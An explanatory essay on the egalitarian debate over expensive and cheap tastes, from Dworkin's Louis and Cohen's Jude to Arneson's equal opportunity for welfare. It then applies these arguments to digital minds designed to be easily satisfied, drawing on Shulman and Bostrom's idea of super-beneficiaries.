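# Expensive tastes, cheap tastes and the claims of digital minds

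## Louis: does an expensive taste deserve a larger share?

In political philosophy, an expensive taste is a preference that makes its bearer need more resources than other people to reach the same level of well-being. A cheap taste lets its bearer reach that level with less. Egalitarians, who hold that justice requires people to have equal amounts of something, have argued since 1981 about whether either kind of taste should change the size of a person's share. The argument began with human cases, many about food and drink. It has since spread to digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware and whose interests matter for their own sake), because these might include what Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

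The dispute rests on a question that the economist Amartya Sen asked in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?". If people should be equal, what should they be equal in? Money is the obvious answer, and satisfaction is another. The two conflict because people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same income, so equalising satisfaction requires unequal incomes. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) set up the problem in those terms and gave the debate several of its best-known examples.

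Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, reads it as either enjoyment or preference satisfaction. A person's preference is satisfied when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she knows it. A person's conversion rate is the welfare she gets from one unit of resources.

Equality of welfare is the view that resources should be distributed to make people as equal as possible in welfare. Equality of resources, Dworkin's own view, holds that people should have equal shares of resources, whatever welfare they get from them. Utilitarians would instead distribute resources to produce the greatest total welfare.

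Suppose there are 110 units of resources to divide between two people. A gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources and B gets 10. (Real people usually get less out of each extra unit the more they already have. The example ignores that.)

| Rule | A's resources | B's resources | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of resources | 55 | 55 | 55 | 550 | 605 |
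| Equality of welfare | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Greatest total | 0 | 110 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

An even split would give A and B 55 units each. Because B is ten times as efficient as A at converting units into welfare, equality of welfare would give B only 10 units and A 100, while the greatest total would give B all 110. Equalising welfare requires shares to vary inversely with conversion rates, so if B's rate rose to 100, B would get only about 1.1 units, and both would have a welfare of about 109. The greatest total requires giving everything to whoever has the higher rate, so B would get all 110 units even with a rate of 1.01.

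Whether 100 units for A looks fair depends largely on why A's rate is so low. It may look fair if A is blind and needs expensive help to live as well as B does, but most people will think it unfair if A is miserable without champagne.

### The epicure

In a 1982 essay, in a passage that Cohen quotes, John Rawls compared a person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with another who is "distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes". Equality of welfare requires a higher income for the epicure, and Rawls thought that this counted against it. He wanted to compare people's shares of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, regardless of how much their tastes cost to satisfy. He argued that citizens have some part in forming their own preferences and can take responsibility for them, and that paying the epicure extra would treat people as "passive carriers of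 desires".

Cohen objected that Rawls treats effort differently. Rawls declines to reward people for working harder, because willingness to make an effort depends partly on natural ability and circumstances, and nobody can work out how large that part is. Yet he expects the epicure to pay in full for an expensive taste, even though he accepts that people are only partly responsible for their tastes too. This is a fair complaint, and it gives egalitarians a reason to look for an argument against the epicure that does not depend on whose fault the taste is, such as the one Dworkin had offered the year before.

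### The will, the champagne and the claret

Dworkin starts with a rich man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third hopes to go into politics and needs a lot of money to do it, a fourth is a poet with humble needs, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in expensive material. If the father aims at equal welfare, he will leave them different amounts, but if he aims at equal resources, he may well divide the estate evenly, as long as the children are already about equally rich.

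Equality of welfare looks better at first. Money matters because of what it does for people's lives, so equalising bank balances while ignoring those lives seems to mistake the means for the end. Equality of welfare also explains the blind child's claim to more, since blindness makes an equally good life cost more. But an equally good life also costs more for someone who likes champagne than for someone who likes beer, and Dworkin expects most people to deny that the champagne drinker should get a larger share for that reason. He gives the politician and the sculptor a stronger claim than the playboy but a weaker one than the blind child.

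Dworkin uses the case of Louis to argue that defenders of equality of welfare cannot make an exception for differences in welfare that come from tastes in drink without giving up the rule that welfare should be equal.

Louis lives in a society where everyone has equal welfare and, as it happens, equal wealth. He deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and pre-phylloxera claret, wine made before an insect pest wrecked the French vineyards in the nineteenth century. (May (1995), in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*, traces the eggs and claret to a 1973 essay by the economist Kenneth Arrow.) On his old income, Louis now has less welfare than everyone else. Does society owe him more money?

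Dworkin begins by asking why Louis would do this. Louis might be a fraud, who claims a taste he does not have so that he can spend the subsidy on something else, and any society can refuse to pay for fraud. Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, follows Dworkin through the cases in which Louis is sincere. In one, society equalises enjoyment and Louis cares only about enjoyment, so his plan makes no sense because it leaves him with less of it. May gives a similar example with numbers. Everyone starts with 50 units of enjoyment, and Louis drops to 40 when he acquires his taste. Society then transfers resources to him from the others, which lowers their enjoyment, until everyone, including Louis, has 48.

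A sensible Louis must therefore care about something besides enjoyment. Perhaps he thinks a life with fine claret in it is better, even if it is no more enjoyable. Dworkin calls a person's own judgement of the value of his life as a whole "overall success". Society then has trouble objecting to Louis's claim, because he wants only as much enjoyment as the others have, which is what equality of welfare entitles him to. He does hope to gain in overall success, but society does not distribute by that measure, and some of his neighbours may already have more of it than he does.

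Society could instead equalise overall success. Louis's claim would then depend on how he regards his former life. If he still thinks it was as good as he always believed, he can go back to it, and he has no claim. But if he has decided on reflection that it was worth much less, the original division rested on a mistake, and he is asking only for what he would have received had he realised this at the start.

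By society's own measure, Louis has less welfare than other people and wants only to catch up with them. Dworkin still thinks that society should turn him down, and expects his readers to agree. He proposes that Louis may make whatever he can of his own fair share but may not take from anyone else's. "Fair share" here has to mean an amount that society can work out without looking at welfare. If it meant the amount that brings a person up to equal welfare, Louis would have less than his fair share and the others would have more than theirs. Dworkin concludes that if society settles Louis's claim by appeal to shares worked out without looking at welfare, it has stopped treating equality of welfare as the basic rule and is relying on a different theory of what people are entitled to.

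May discusses another way to defend equality of welfare, which Dworkin considered and rejected. Expensive tastes tie up resources in a few hands and so lower average welfare. A society could therefore refuse to pay Louis for the sake of efficiency and still believe that equality means equal welfare. Dworkin replies that the objection to paying Louis comes from equality itself, because the payment would be unfair to the others whatever it did to average welfare. May finds this troubling, because a person could feel just as strongly that Louis should not be paid, but for reasons of efficiency. The intuition about Louis alone doesn't seem to settle whether Dworkin or this person is right.

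### Jack, Jill and reasonable regret

Earlier in the same paper, Dworkin reached the idea of fair shares by a different argument. Jack and Jill have equal resources. Both are healthy and moderately successful at work, and they get about the same enjoyment from day to day. But Jack has been looking at genre paintings and thinks that any ordinary busy life is full of value, while Jill has been reading Nietzsche and thinks that such lives, including her own, amount to very little. Jack would therefore rate his own life much higher than Jill would rate hers. A society that equalised overall success would have to move money from Jack to Jill until she felt a little better about her life. Dworkin sees no reason for the transfer, since Jack and Jill lead much the same life and differ in how valuable they believe it is.

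If society instead asked Jack and Jill how far their lives fall short of the best ones they can imagine, it would have to move money from Jill to Jack because of a fantasy. Jack believes that with unlimited resources he could discover how the universe began, so he rates his present life at a small fraction of what it might be. Jill thinks nobody can discover this, and she has no comparable dream.

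Dworkin argues that a difference in overall success matters to justice only if it is a difference in what people can reasonably regret. People can reasonably regret that they lack normal powers or never had the resources they were entitled to, but not that they won't live as long as Methuselah or don't have an unfairly large share of the world's wealth. So society must know what Jill is entitled to before it can work out how much she can reasonably regret. It cannot use equality of overall success to decide what she is entitled to, because it would already need to know that to apply the theory.

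Dworkin also considers a revised proposal, in which society would measure everyone's regret against the life they would have had under an equal division of resources, then redistribute resources until the regrets were equal. Jill might end up with more than Jack. Jack could then complain that he has less than the equal share that was assumed to be his due when regret was measured, and Dworkin thinks there would be no good answer to this complaint.

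Nicholas accuses Dworkin of assuming what he needs to prove. A taste is "expensive" only in terms of resources, and someone who really believes that welfare is what counts has no reason to mind that Louis's dinners use more of them. On that view, Louis has less of what matters, so he should get the money. Nicholas is right that Dworkin has given such a person very little reason to reconsider. The argument from Louis works on people who want to equalise welfare but also want to refuse him, who then have to explain how they can do both. That is probably most people who are drawn to equality of welfare, but anyone willing to pay for the claret can reject the argument.

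Even if fair shares do not depend on welfare, they need not be equal shares of resources. When Dworkin discusses regret, he mentions equal shares only as one possible theory of fair shares, and a theory based on Rawls's primary goods looks like another.

### The auction

Dworkin made his positive case in the second part of the essay, also published in 1981. As Nicholas explains it, Dworkin argues that treating people as equals means giving each an equal share of resources to devote to a life, and that the cost of a life is what other people give up so that someone can lead it. If Louis drinks the claret, somebody else goes without. People should choose their lives with that cost in mind and cover it from their own share.

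It is not obvious what an equal share would be when people want different things. Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island, with no rescue likely for years. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer offers everything on the island in lots, splits a lot if someone wants to bid for only part of it, and keeps changing the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer and nobody wants to run the process again. No survivor then prefers another's bundle of goods to her own, since she could have bid for that bundle instead, so the outcome passes what Dworkin calls the envy test.

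The envy test would not be enough without the auction, and Dworkin uses Louis's menu again to show why. Suppose that whoever divides up the island first trades everything on it for plovers' eggs and claret, then hands out identical bundles. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, but, as May explains, a survivor who hates claret still has good reason to feel unfairly treated. In an auction of the island's original goods, her bids would influence which bundles are available.

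On the island, Louis could have his eggs if he outbid the others for them and gave up something else. The price would depend on how many eggs there were and how many other people liked them. Dworkin treats both as background facts, so no one owes anyone anything if Louis is lucky or unlucky in them. In the example with 110 units, A and B would get 55 clamshells each, regardless of their conversion rates.

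But giving everyone the same number of clamshells would leave a blind survivor worse off than the rest, and equality of welfare easily explains why that matters. Dworkin responds by counting physical and mental powers among a person's resources. He then asks how much insurance the average person would have bought against a handicap if everyone had faced the same risk of it, and compensates people who have the handicap at that level. He does not extend this to tastes, except for cravings that a person wishes they did not have.

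Cohen thinks the right reason to refuse Louis is that he brought his expensive taste on himself, and that Dworkin passed over this reason too quickly. An egalitarian can say that shares are fair when they give people equal opportunity for welfare, a proposal Cohen takes from Richard Arneson (1989). Louis had the same opportunity as his neighbours and used it to teach himself to need claret, so an egalitarian can refuse him anything extra and still care about welfare. Cohen thinks the same definition of fair shares would also work for reasonable regret. Dworkin distinguishes preferences from resources, while Cohen distinguishes choice from luck. Louis gets nothing extra on either view, because his taste is a preference and he chose it.

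## Paul and Jude: unchosen tastes and cheap ones

Dworkin and Cohen agree about Louis but disagree about people who never chose their expensive tastes. Cohen thinks egalitarians object mainly to exploitation and to brute luck, which is good or bad fortune that does not result from a risk the person could have avoided. A man who cannot help having an expensive taste has bad brute luck, but a man who is weak because he recklessly failed to develop his strength does not, even though strength is a resource. Because preferences and resources can each result from either choice or luck, Cohen's distinction between choice and luck does not match Dworkin's distinction between preferences and resources.

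Cohen also thinks that Dworkin's line appeals to people only because they mistake it for Cohen's. Dworkin writes of people forming their ambitions and deciding what sort of lives they want. But people form only some of their preferences. Someone can choose a career, for example, without having chosen to prefer it. People also form some of their abilities.

Cohen's and Dworkin's lines give different results for Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fred can afford his hobby because fishing is cheap, but Paul cannot afford photography. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as communities already subsidise leisure facilities. Dworkin would not, because Paul has as much money as Fred and could go fishing just as easily, so he has no reason to envy Fred's share.

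Cohen supposes that photography costs more than fishing because many people want to fish and few want to take pictures, so only fishing equipment is made cheaper by mass production. This is awkward for Dworkin, who wants to compensate people when other people's demands deny them satisfying work. Cohen finds it absurd to compensate for that bad luck in work but not in leisure. According to Clayton (2000) in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, Dworkin replies that other people's preferences are not resources but are among the facts that determine what it is fair for anyone to have. That doesn't obviously explain why work should be treated differently from leisure.

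Cohen has a more persuasive example than photography. Some people are very sensitive to cold and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as everyone else. By Dworkin's definition they have an expensive taste, but few egalitarians would tell them to put up with being cold.

### Equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, used the idea of choice to develop a full alternative to equality of welfare. He pictures each person at the start of adulthood facing a decision tree, in which choices lead with some probability to various outcomes, and those outcomes lead to further choices. The branches are the lives the person might lead. Arneson works out the expected welfare of each branch, counting the self-interested preferences the person would have after thinking clearly with full information. Two people have equal opportunity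 for welfare if the best course open to each offers the same expected welfare, the second-best course does too, and so on down the list.

Suppose Fred's best option offers 90 units of welfare and Paul's only 60, because all of Paul's better options require cameras he cannot afford. Their opportunities are unequal, so Paul has a claim. Louis has no claim, because he had options as good as his neighbours' and chose a worse one. Someone who gambles and loses, or who gives up personal welfare to save the whales, has no claim either. Arneson thinks other people need not make up the difference in these cases, though he doesn't blame anyone for their choices.

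Equal decision trees are not enough if some people are worse at finding or following the good branches. Arneson therefore requires that people be equally able to handle their options, or that better options make up for weaker abilities, or that people be responsible for their own weaker abilities. In a 1995 postscript he said more simply that everyone should have the same expected welfare if they behave as prudently as one could reasonably expect of them.

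The postscript also corrects Arneson's mistaken 1989 claim that when opportunities are equal, any remaining inequality is within people's control. Lightning may strike Smith and miss Jones, who is standing next to him. Smith is then worse off through no fault of his own, even though their expected welfare was the same. A stricter rule would require equally prudent people to end up with equal welfare, but two people who freely agreed to gamble against each other would then violate it. Arneson called the choice between the two versions "a tricky matter" and did not settle it.

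### Tiny Tim and the man with painful arms

Cohen preferred Arneson's view to equality of welfare but did not accept it. One of his reasons is the case of Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Tim is so cheerful that he needs very little to stay happy, so he has plenty of both welfare and opportunity for it. Cohen thinks egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair, without first asking how happy he was. Tim's happiness is not in itself a reason to refuse him, although miserable people around him might come first if the same money could cure their misery.

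A defender of welfare could say that nobody asks about happiness because disability usually makes people unhappy and checking each case would cost too much. Cohen finds this unconvincing, and the example seems to support him, since most people will still want Tim to have the wheelchair even though he is stipulated to be happy.

In the postscript, Arneson answers that the problem is the measure of welfare. If a good life needs certain things whether or not a person misses them, Tim may be badly off however contented he is, and equal opportunity for welfare can justify giving him the wheelchair. This answer preserves the principle but gives up the idea that people are well off whenever their own desires are satisfied. It also brings Arneson much closer to Cohen, who wants to count resources alongside satisfaction.

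Cohen's other case counts against Dworkin. A man can move his arms better than most people can, but he suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Cohen distinguishes between what is difficult for a person and what is costly. Revealing a damaging secret is easy but costly, and so is moving his arms for this man. A theory that compensates only for missing powers therefore gives no reason to buy him the medicine, yet Cohen is sure that egalitarians would want to buy it.

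Cohen agrees that the man lacks the power to move his arms without pain, but thinks that anyone who counts this as a lack of resources is really counting welfare. Clayton thinks Dworkin can answer Cohen by applying the envy test to anything a person values, including freedom from pain, since the man would envy people whose arms don't hurt. This deals with the case, but only by letting pain count for its own sake, which is most of what Cohen wanted.

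Cohen's own proposal is equal access to advantage, which corrects disadvantages in resources or welfare for which the person is not responsible. He says "access" because a weak person may have the same opportunities as a strong one and still be less able to use them. He could not say exactly what counts as an advantage or how to weigh one kind against another, and he hoped that somebody would find a more basic measure. Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, regrets that the idea of advantage never became clear, but she suggests accepting the most plausible measure even if it turns out to be untidy.

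### Jude

The missing weights matter a great deal in the case of Jude, whom Dworkin introduced in 1981. Jude starts with very modest desires and needs much less money than other people to be equally well off. Then he reads Hemingway and cultivates a desire to watch bullfights. He now needs more money, but still less than everyone else. Cohen calls tastes like Jude's "cheap expensive tastes".

According to Clayton, Dworkin introduced Jude to cast doubt on the importance of choice. Jude, like Louis, deliberately made himself more expensive to satisfy. If that choice disqualifies Louis from compensation, it should also disqualify Jude, but refusing Jude seems harsh when he has so much less than everyone else.

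The following numbers, which are not Cohen's, illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that most people need 100 units of resources to reach a welfare of 100. Jude needed 40 before he read Hemingway, and he needs 70 now. His welfare is proportional to his resources, and his society is so large that his share makes no real difference to anyone else's.

| View | Jude's resources | Jude's welfare |
|---|---|---|
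| Equality of welfare | 70 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity for welfare (Arneson) | 40 | 57 |
| Equality of resources (Dworkin) | 100 | 143 |
| Equal access to advantage (Cohen) | between 70 and 100 | between 100 and 143 |

On Arneson's view, as Cohen reads it, Jude has to stay poor. With 40 units he had the same opportunity for welfare as everyone else, and he could have chosen not to develop a taste for the bullfights he read about in Hemingway. Under equality of resources, by contrast, he gets a full share because his tastes and how he acquired them are irrelevant.

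Cohen rejects both answers. He sees no obvious injustice in giving Jude enough to travel to Spain, since Jude would then have only as much welfare as other people and still have fewer resources. But he thinks it reasonable to ask Jude to accept somewhat less than a full share of resources, because Jude is lucky to get so much welfare out of what he has. A person can have too little of either resources or welfare even when he has enough of the other.

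Cohen does not say how large the deduction should be. If advantage were a simple average of resources and welfare, Jude would have the same advantage as everyone else at about 82 units. If welfare counted twice as much as resources, the figure would be about 78.

It is also unclear why Jude's choice doesn't count against him, given that Louis's does. Cohen's best reply may be that 40 units was never a fair share for Jude, because it left him so far behind in resources. With the simple average, Jude should have had about 57 units before he read Hemingway, and he could have spent the extra on bullfights without asking for more. But he now needs 70 to reach average welfare, and this reply justifies that much only if resources make up more than about 71 per cent of advantage.

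Cohen himself admits in a footnote that he does not "feel comfortable about this victory", because it depends on the mixed measure of advantage that he already found suspect. He was right to worry, because a theory with two measures and no rule for weighing them can support almost any share for Jude between 70 and 100. It therefore agrees with most people's reaction to the case but does little to explain it.

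### Cravings and prices

Dworkin's exception for unwanted cravings would help someone who finds tap water unbearable but accepts that there is no good reason to prefer bottled water, an example that Clayton reports. Dworkin treats such a craving as a handicap because it gets in the way of the life the person wants. He thinks people should pay for the tastes they endorse, since those tastes are part of the life they want.

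Cohen replies that some people never reflect on their cravings enough to wish them away, and it would be unfair to refuse these people help for that reason. His main objection concerns people who are glad to have their tastes. A man who loves music that is hard to obtain probably doesn't want to stop loving it. He regrets only that it is expensive. Cohen thinks the man can take responsibility for his taste and still deny responsibility for its price.

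Arneson has a similar example. Two poor tribes receive the same subsidy. They are alike except that one uses peyote in its religious ceremonies and the other uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote suddenly rises, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

T. M. Scanlon's best objection to Cohen's emphasis on choice also came from religion. A believer raised in a strict faith may suffer from guilt he never chose, yet it would be odd to compensate him for it. Cohen responded by amending his view to say that society should compensate people for disadvantages that they did not choose and would choose not to suffer from. The believer has no claim on this view because he thinks he ought to feel guilty, but people who love Alban Berg's music still have one because they would gladly do without the high price of hearing it.

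Dworkin answered Cohen at length in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). Clayton sets out two replies. The first is that Cohen's view collapses into equality of welfare if applied to welfare alone. Louis chose to cultivate his taste for claret, but only because of a deeper conviction that he did not choose. Every chosen taste depends in this way on something unchosen, so if people must pay only for the tastes they are responsible for, they will never have to pay for any.

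The collapse doesn't follow, because Louis could be responsible for acting on a conviction even though he didn't choose it. Cohen had already allowed that choices can be more or less genuine, and that the more relevant information a person had, the less he can complain about the result. Arneson concedes that his view would coincide with equality of welfare if hard determinism were true (if causes beyond people's control fixed every choice and nobody was responsible for anything). Dworkin would need to show something like that, which he can't do just by pointing out that people have convictions they didn't choose.

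Dworkin's second reply is stronger. He thinks it would be bizarre for a man to ask for pity or money because he had the bad luck to find Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop. Clayton develops this into a test: a person can claim to be worse off than someone else because of a taste only if he would rather have the other person's taste. In his example, David and Michael both love football until Michael comes to love cricket, which costs more. Michael's welfare falls, but he is delighted by the change. Since he thinks his life is now more successful than David's, it is hard to see why David should compensate him.

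Paul is less like Michael than he seems. He wouldn't swap photography for fishing, so he fails the test as stated. But Clayton also puts the point in terms of how successful people think their lives are, and Paul may well think his life is going worse than Fred's, since Fred fishes whenever he likes and Paul can rarely take a picture.

Insurance might offer a compromise. Cohen asked why people who can insure against disabilities in Dworkin's imaginary market cannot also insure against ending up with tastes that happen to be expensive. In *How generous should egalitarians be?*, Stemplowska explains that Dworkin thinks anyone who took out such a policy would be failing to take responsibility for what they value. Stemplowska would keep the market but let it cover more of the things people care about. Paul might then receive whatever people would typically have insured for, which could be much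 less than he would need to be level with Fred.

### Cohen changes his mind

Cohen returned to the subject in a 2004 essay, "Expensive Taste Rides Again". Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, uses an example to explain what changed. Steve and Harry have £10 each. A hamburger costs £2 and a steak costs £10. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a hamburger and 1 from a steak, and Steve gets the reverse. So Harry can buy 50 units of welfare and Steve only 10. Steve used to have Harry's taste and deliberately replaced it with his present one.

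Like Louis, Steve chose his taste. But suppose that steaks also cost £2 at the time, and that Steve could not have foreseen the rise in price. Then he did not choose the expense. Cohen made clear in 2004 that responsibility for the expense was what mattered, so on his view Steve should get help. Dworkin, replying in the same volume, called this "bad price luck", as opposed to the bad luck of having the preference at all.

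Cohen also went further and separated brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that rest on a judgement that something is valuable. He no longer thought that people should pay for an expensive taste of the second kind merely because they had chosen it or could get rid of it. Expecting them to give it up would mean asking them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Dworkin refuses to compensate people for tastes they identify with, whereas Cohen had come to see that identification as a reason to compensate them.

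Louis took up claret because he thought it would make his life better, so he too acted on a value judgement, and Cohen's new rule seems to entitle him to the money. Cohen still hinted that he would refuse snobs and people who had gambled on being able to afford their tastes. Knight finds this puzzling, and reports that Dworkin did too, because snobs and gamblers also act on value judgements.

Knight then asks which expensive tastes Cohen could still refuse to compensate. They would have to be both chosen and brute, and Knight finds it hard to think of any. Suppose Jerry sets out to acquire a taste for Diet Coke. He must see some point in doing so, so the taste rests on a judgement. If he tries it out of curiosity, he has judged that it is worth finding out how it tastes. If he orders it because he makes his decisions by rolling dice, he presumably thinks that this is a good way to live. If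 he drinks it on pure impulse, he may have made no judgement, but Knight thinks it would be even less reasonable to deny him compensation for that. Knight concludes that Cohen must either draw an arbitrary line or compensate people for nearly every expensive taste. The second option would leave Cohen very close to equality of welfare, and he would still have to answer Dworkin's objection.

Some of these judgements, such as curiosity about a soft drink, are very shallow, and Cohen could say that he meant only convictions that people would find it painful to act against. Knight's own solution allows for this, because he suggests that a value judgement may reduce a person's responsibility for a taste, and may do so more the harder it is to resist. If one theatre lover would be in anguish if he had to stay away and another would hardly mind, the first would have the better claim to a subsidy.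 Compensation would depend on responsibility, as in Cohen's original view, and Louis's claim would depend partly on how hard it would have been for him to leave the claret alone.

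## Digital minds designed to be easy to satisfy

Jude was easy to satisfy because he happened to want little. The designer of a digital mind could make it want far less than Jude did, or get far more satisfaction from whatever it receives.

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an extreme version, "utility monsters" that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give such a monster whatever it can use, and Nozick thought this counted against the theory. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life worth millions of times as much as the best human life, but he argued in 1984 that a large enough population could have a similar effect.

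Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could turn this thought experiment into a practical problem. They use the term "super-beneficiary" because they think "utility monster" is a potentially offensive name for a being that might have a wonderful life. A "super-patient", by contrast, is a being whose interests would count for more than a human's because it had a higher moral status. Many philosophers deny that anything could have a higher status than humans, but equal status and superhuman efficiency are enough to give a super-beneficiary a very strong claim.

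Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might achieve superhuman welfare. These minds might reproduce faster than humans, live more cheaply, think faster, spend more of their time in pleasure, feel more intense pleasures, have preferences that cost less to satisfy, have stronger preferences, achieve more of other goods such as knowledge and friendship, or be whatever size produces the most welfare for its cost.

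### The red button and the fourteen stars

Nobody knows whether a computer could feel pleasure, but an argument based on easily satisfied preferences avoids that controversy. On a common view, a preference is just part of a good explanation of how a goal-directed system behaves, and a computer could clearly have preferences in that sense. Shulman and Bostrom give two examples. One mind wants there to be at least fourteen stars, which is already the case. Another wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once, which almost anyone could do.

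Both minds have everything they could want, so if welfare is preference satisfaction, they fare well. Many people will doubt that such lives are very good. Some philosophers who accept preference theories have similar doubts about odd human preferences, so they count only preferences that meet certain conditions.

One condition is that the preference must be reasonable. This excludes an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, and a strict version would presumably exclude the button too. Another is that the mind must endorse the preference, for example by wanting to have it. A third is that the preference must come with the right feelings or behaviour, such as joy, stress, smiling or focused attention. The philosopher Chris Heathwood holds a related view, that satisfying a desire makes someone better off only if they are genuinely attracted to its object, not merely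 disposed to pursue it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to AI systems. If genuine attraction has to be felt, the controversy about consciousness applies here too.

Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could probably meet all these conditions. The designer can build in endorsement and the accompanying behaviour. To make the preferences reasonable, the designer can replace the button with preferences for love, knowledge, company and achievement, which people commonly accept as contributing to well-being, and supply close analogues of these in virtual reality. This is a good answer, but it makes the mind more expensive. A mind that wants friends needs somebody to befriend, and if those friends are digital minds, someone has to run them too. That might still cost much less than a human life, but it would cost far more than one press of a button.

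### One button mind and 110 copies

A preference that takes few resources to satisfy does not by itself make a mind a utility monster. The preference about the button is satiable, meaning that once it is fully satisfied, more resources add nothing, whereas Nozick's monster always gains from more resources.

Suppose a button mind and A have to share 110 units of resources. A gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit, while the button mind gets 10 from its first unit and nothing from the rest. Total welfare is therefore greatest when the button mind gets 1 unit and A gets 109. In the original example, B got 10 units of welfare from every unit of resources, so maximizing total welfare meant giving B everything. With enough copies of the button mind, each with its own button, it would likewise mean giving the copies everything.

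| Who shares 110 units with A | A's resources under greatest total | The others' resources | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 1 button mind | 109 | 1 | 119 |
| 50 button minds | 60 | 50 | 560 |
| 110 button minds | 0 | 110 | 1,100 |

Equality of welfare is a problem even with a single button mind, because the mind's welfare cannot rise above 10. For A and the mind to have equal welfare, A would have to live on 10 units while 99 went unused.

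In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critic working for the consultancy Arb Research objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and collective claims. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being that is unusually efficient, yet the first way they list for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries is rapid reproduction. A huge population of digital minds might produce most of the world's welfare even if it was no more efficient than humans, individually or collectively. The critic allows that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put the passage in the wrong section.

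The critic is right about copying on its own, since 110 copies of A would each still get only 1 unit of welfare from a unit of resources. But copying matters more when preferences are satiable, because every new copy starts with an unpressed button. Each button mind wants only a tiny amount and has no use for a second unit, but a growing population of them can use as many units as there are, so collectively they can have the same claim as B.

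Someone also has to decide whether to make the copies. A utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy lives has a reason to keep making them until the resources run out. Those who follow Jan Narveson, who held that morality is about making people happy, not creating additional happy people, would have no such reason. They would still have to decide how to treat copies that somebody else made.

### How much is a pressed button worth?

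The figure of 10 is invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real one. Economists usually infer the strength of a preference from choices between gambles. If a woman is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of tea and an even chance of champagne or nothing, then tea is halfway between nothing and champagne on her scale. This fixes the relative distances between her own preferences, but not the size of the units. Multiplying every number on her scale by 1,000 would leave all her choices the same, so the numbers can't be compared with anyone else's.

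A button mind reveals even less, because it cares about only two outcomes and there is nothing in between to offer it. "Fully satisfied" means that it is at the top of its own scale, and the top might be worth a thousandth of a unit of human welfare, 10 units or a million.

One solution is to give everyone an equal say, for instance by counting each being's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. Shulman and Bostrom observe that methods of this sort mostly rule out minds with superhumanly strong preferences. But scoring everyone from 0 to 1 would favour minds with cheap tastes. If a mind wanted only to have a button pressed, pressing it would count for as much as raising a human from the worst life she could have to the best.

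Shulman and Bostrom object that equal say might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and would ignore the emotions by which people judge how much they want something. Powerful beings might also refuse to cooperate on terms that gave them no more weight than the powerless. Weighting preferences by bargaining power would solve that last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think it is close to the view that might makes right. If psychological complexity gives a preference its weight, a designer faces a trade-off, because a mind simple enough to run at almost no cost may have very little welfare to gain.

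Pleasure is hard to compare too. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, the critic doubts that some minds can feel more intense pleasures than others, and is drawn to the view that every conscious mind's best pleasure is equally intense. A commenter replied that someone could copy a human brain and change it in small steps, each plausibly making its experiences stronger. This might show that the final mind felt more than the original, though perhaps not how much more. The commenter also objected to treating everyone's range of feeling as equal. If one person's worst pain is 20 times as intense as their best pleasure, and another's is 40 times, no common scale can match the best, worst and neutral points for both. The critic conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the view.

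### Wanting little by design

Even if we could make these comparisons and found that a button mind is as well off as a happy human, it would not be obvious that the mind should get less than the human. Cohen would give Tiny Tim a wheelchair however cheerful he was, and Amartya Sen had a similar worry about people who are content because they have learned to expect little.

Sen wrote in 1985 that someone hungry, ill and homeless may still rank high in happiness if he has "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* concludes that it cannot be right to give people with greater needs less help merely because they are easier to satisfy. Equality of welfare would give them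 less help for that reason.

Sen's argument works because the man has learned to be content while still hungry, so his contentment hides a need. A button mind has no such hunger. If a good life requires knowledge and friendship whether or not anyone wants them, the button mind is badly off, much worse off than Tim. But if welfare is preference satisfaction, the button mind lacks nothing, and Sen's example gives no reason to think otherwise.

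There may still be something wrong with how the mind came to want so little. Poverty can lower people's expectations without anyone intending it, but a designer would choose a digital mind's preferences, perhaps making them easy to satisfy because that suited the designer. Philosophers have debated this mainly in the case of AI servants that enjoy serving. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that Steve Petersen thinks it permissible to create them. He argues that if the servants take joy in their work, and their desires would survive careful reflection, they are like an employee who really enjoys washing dishes.

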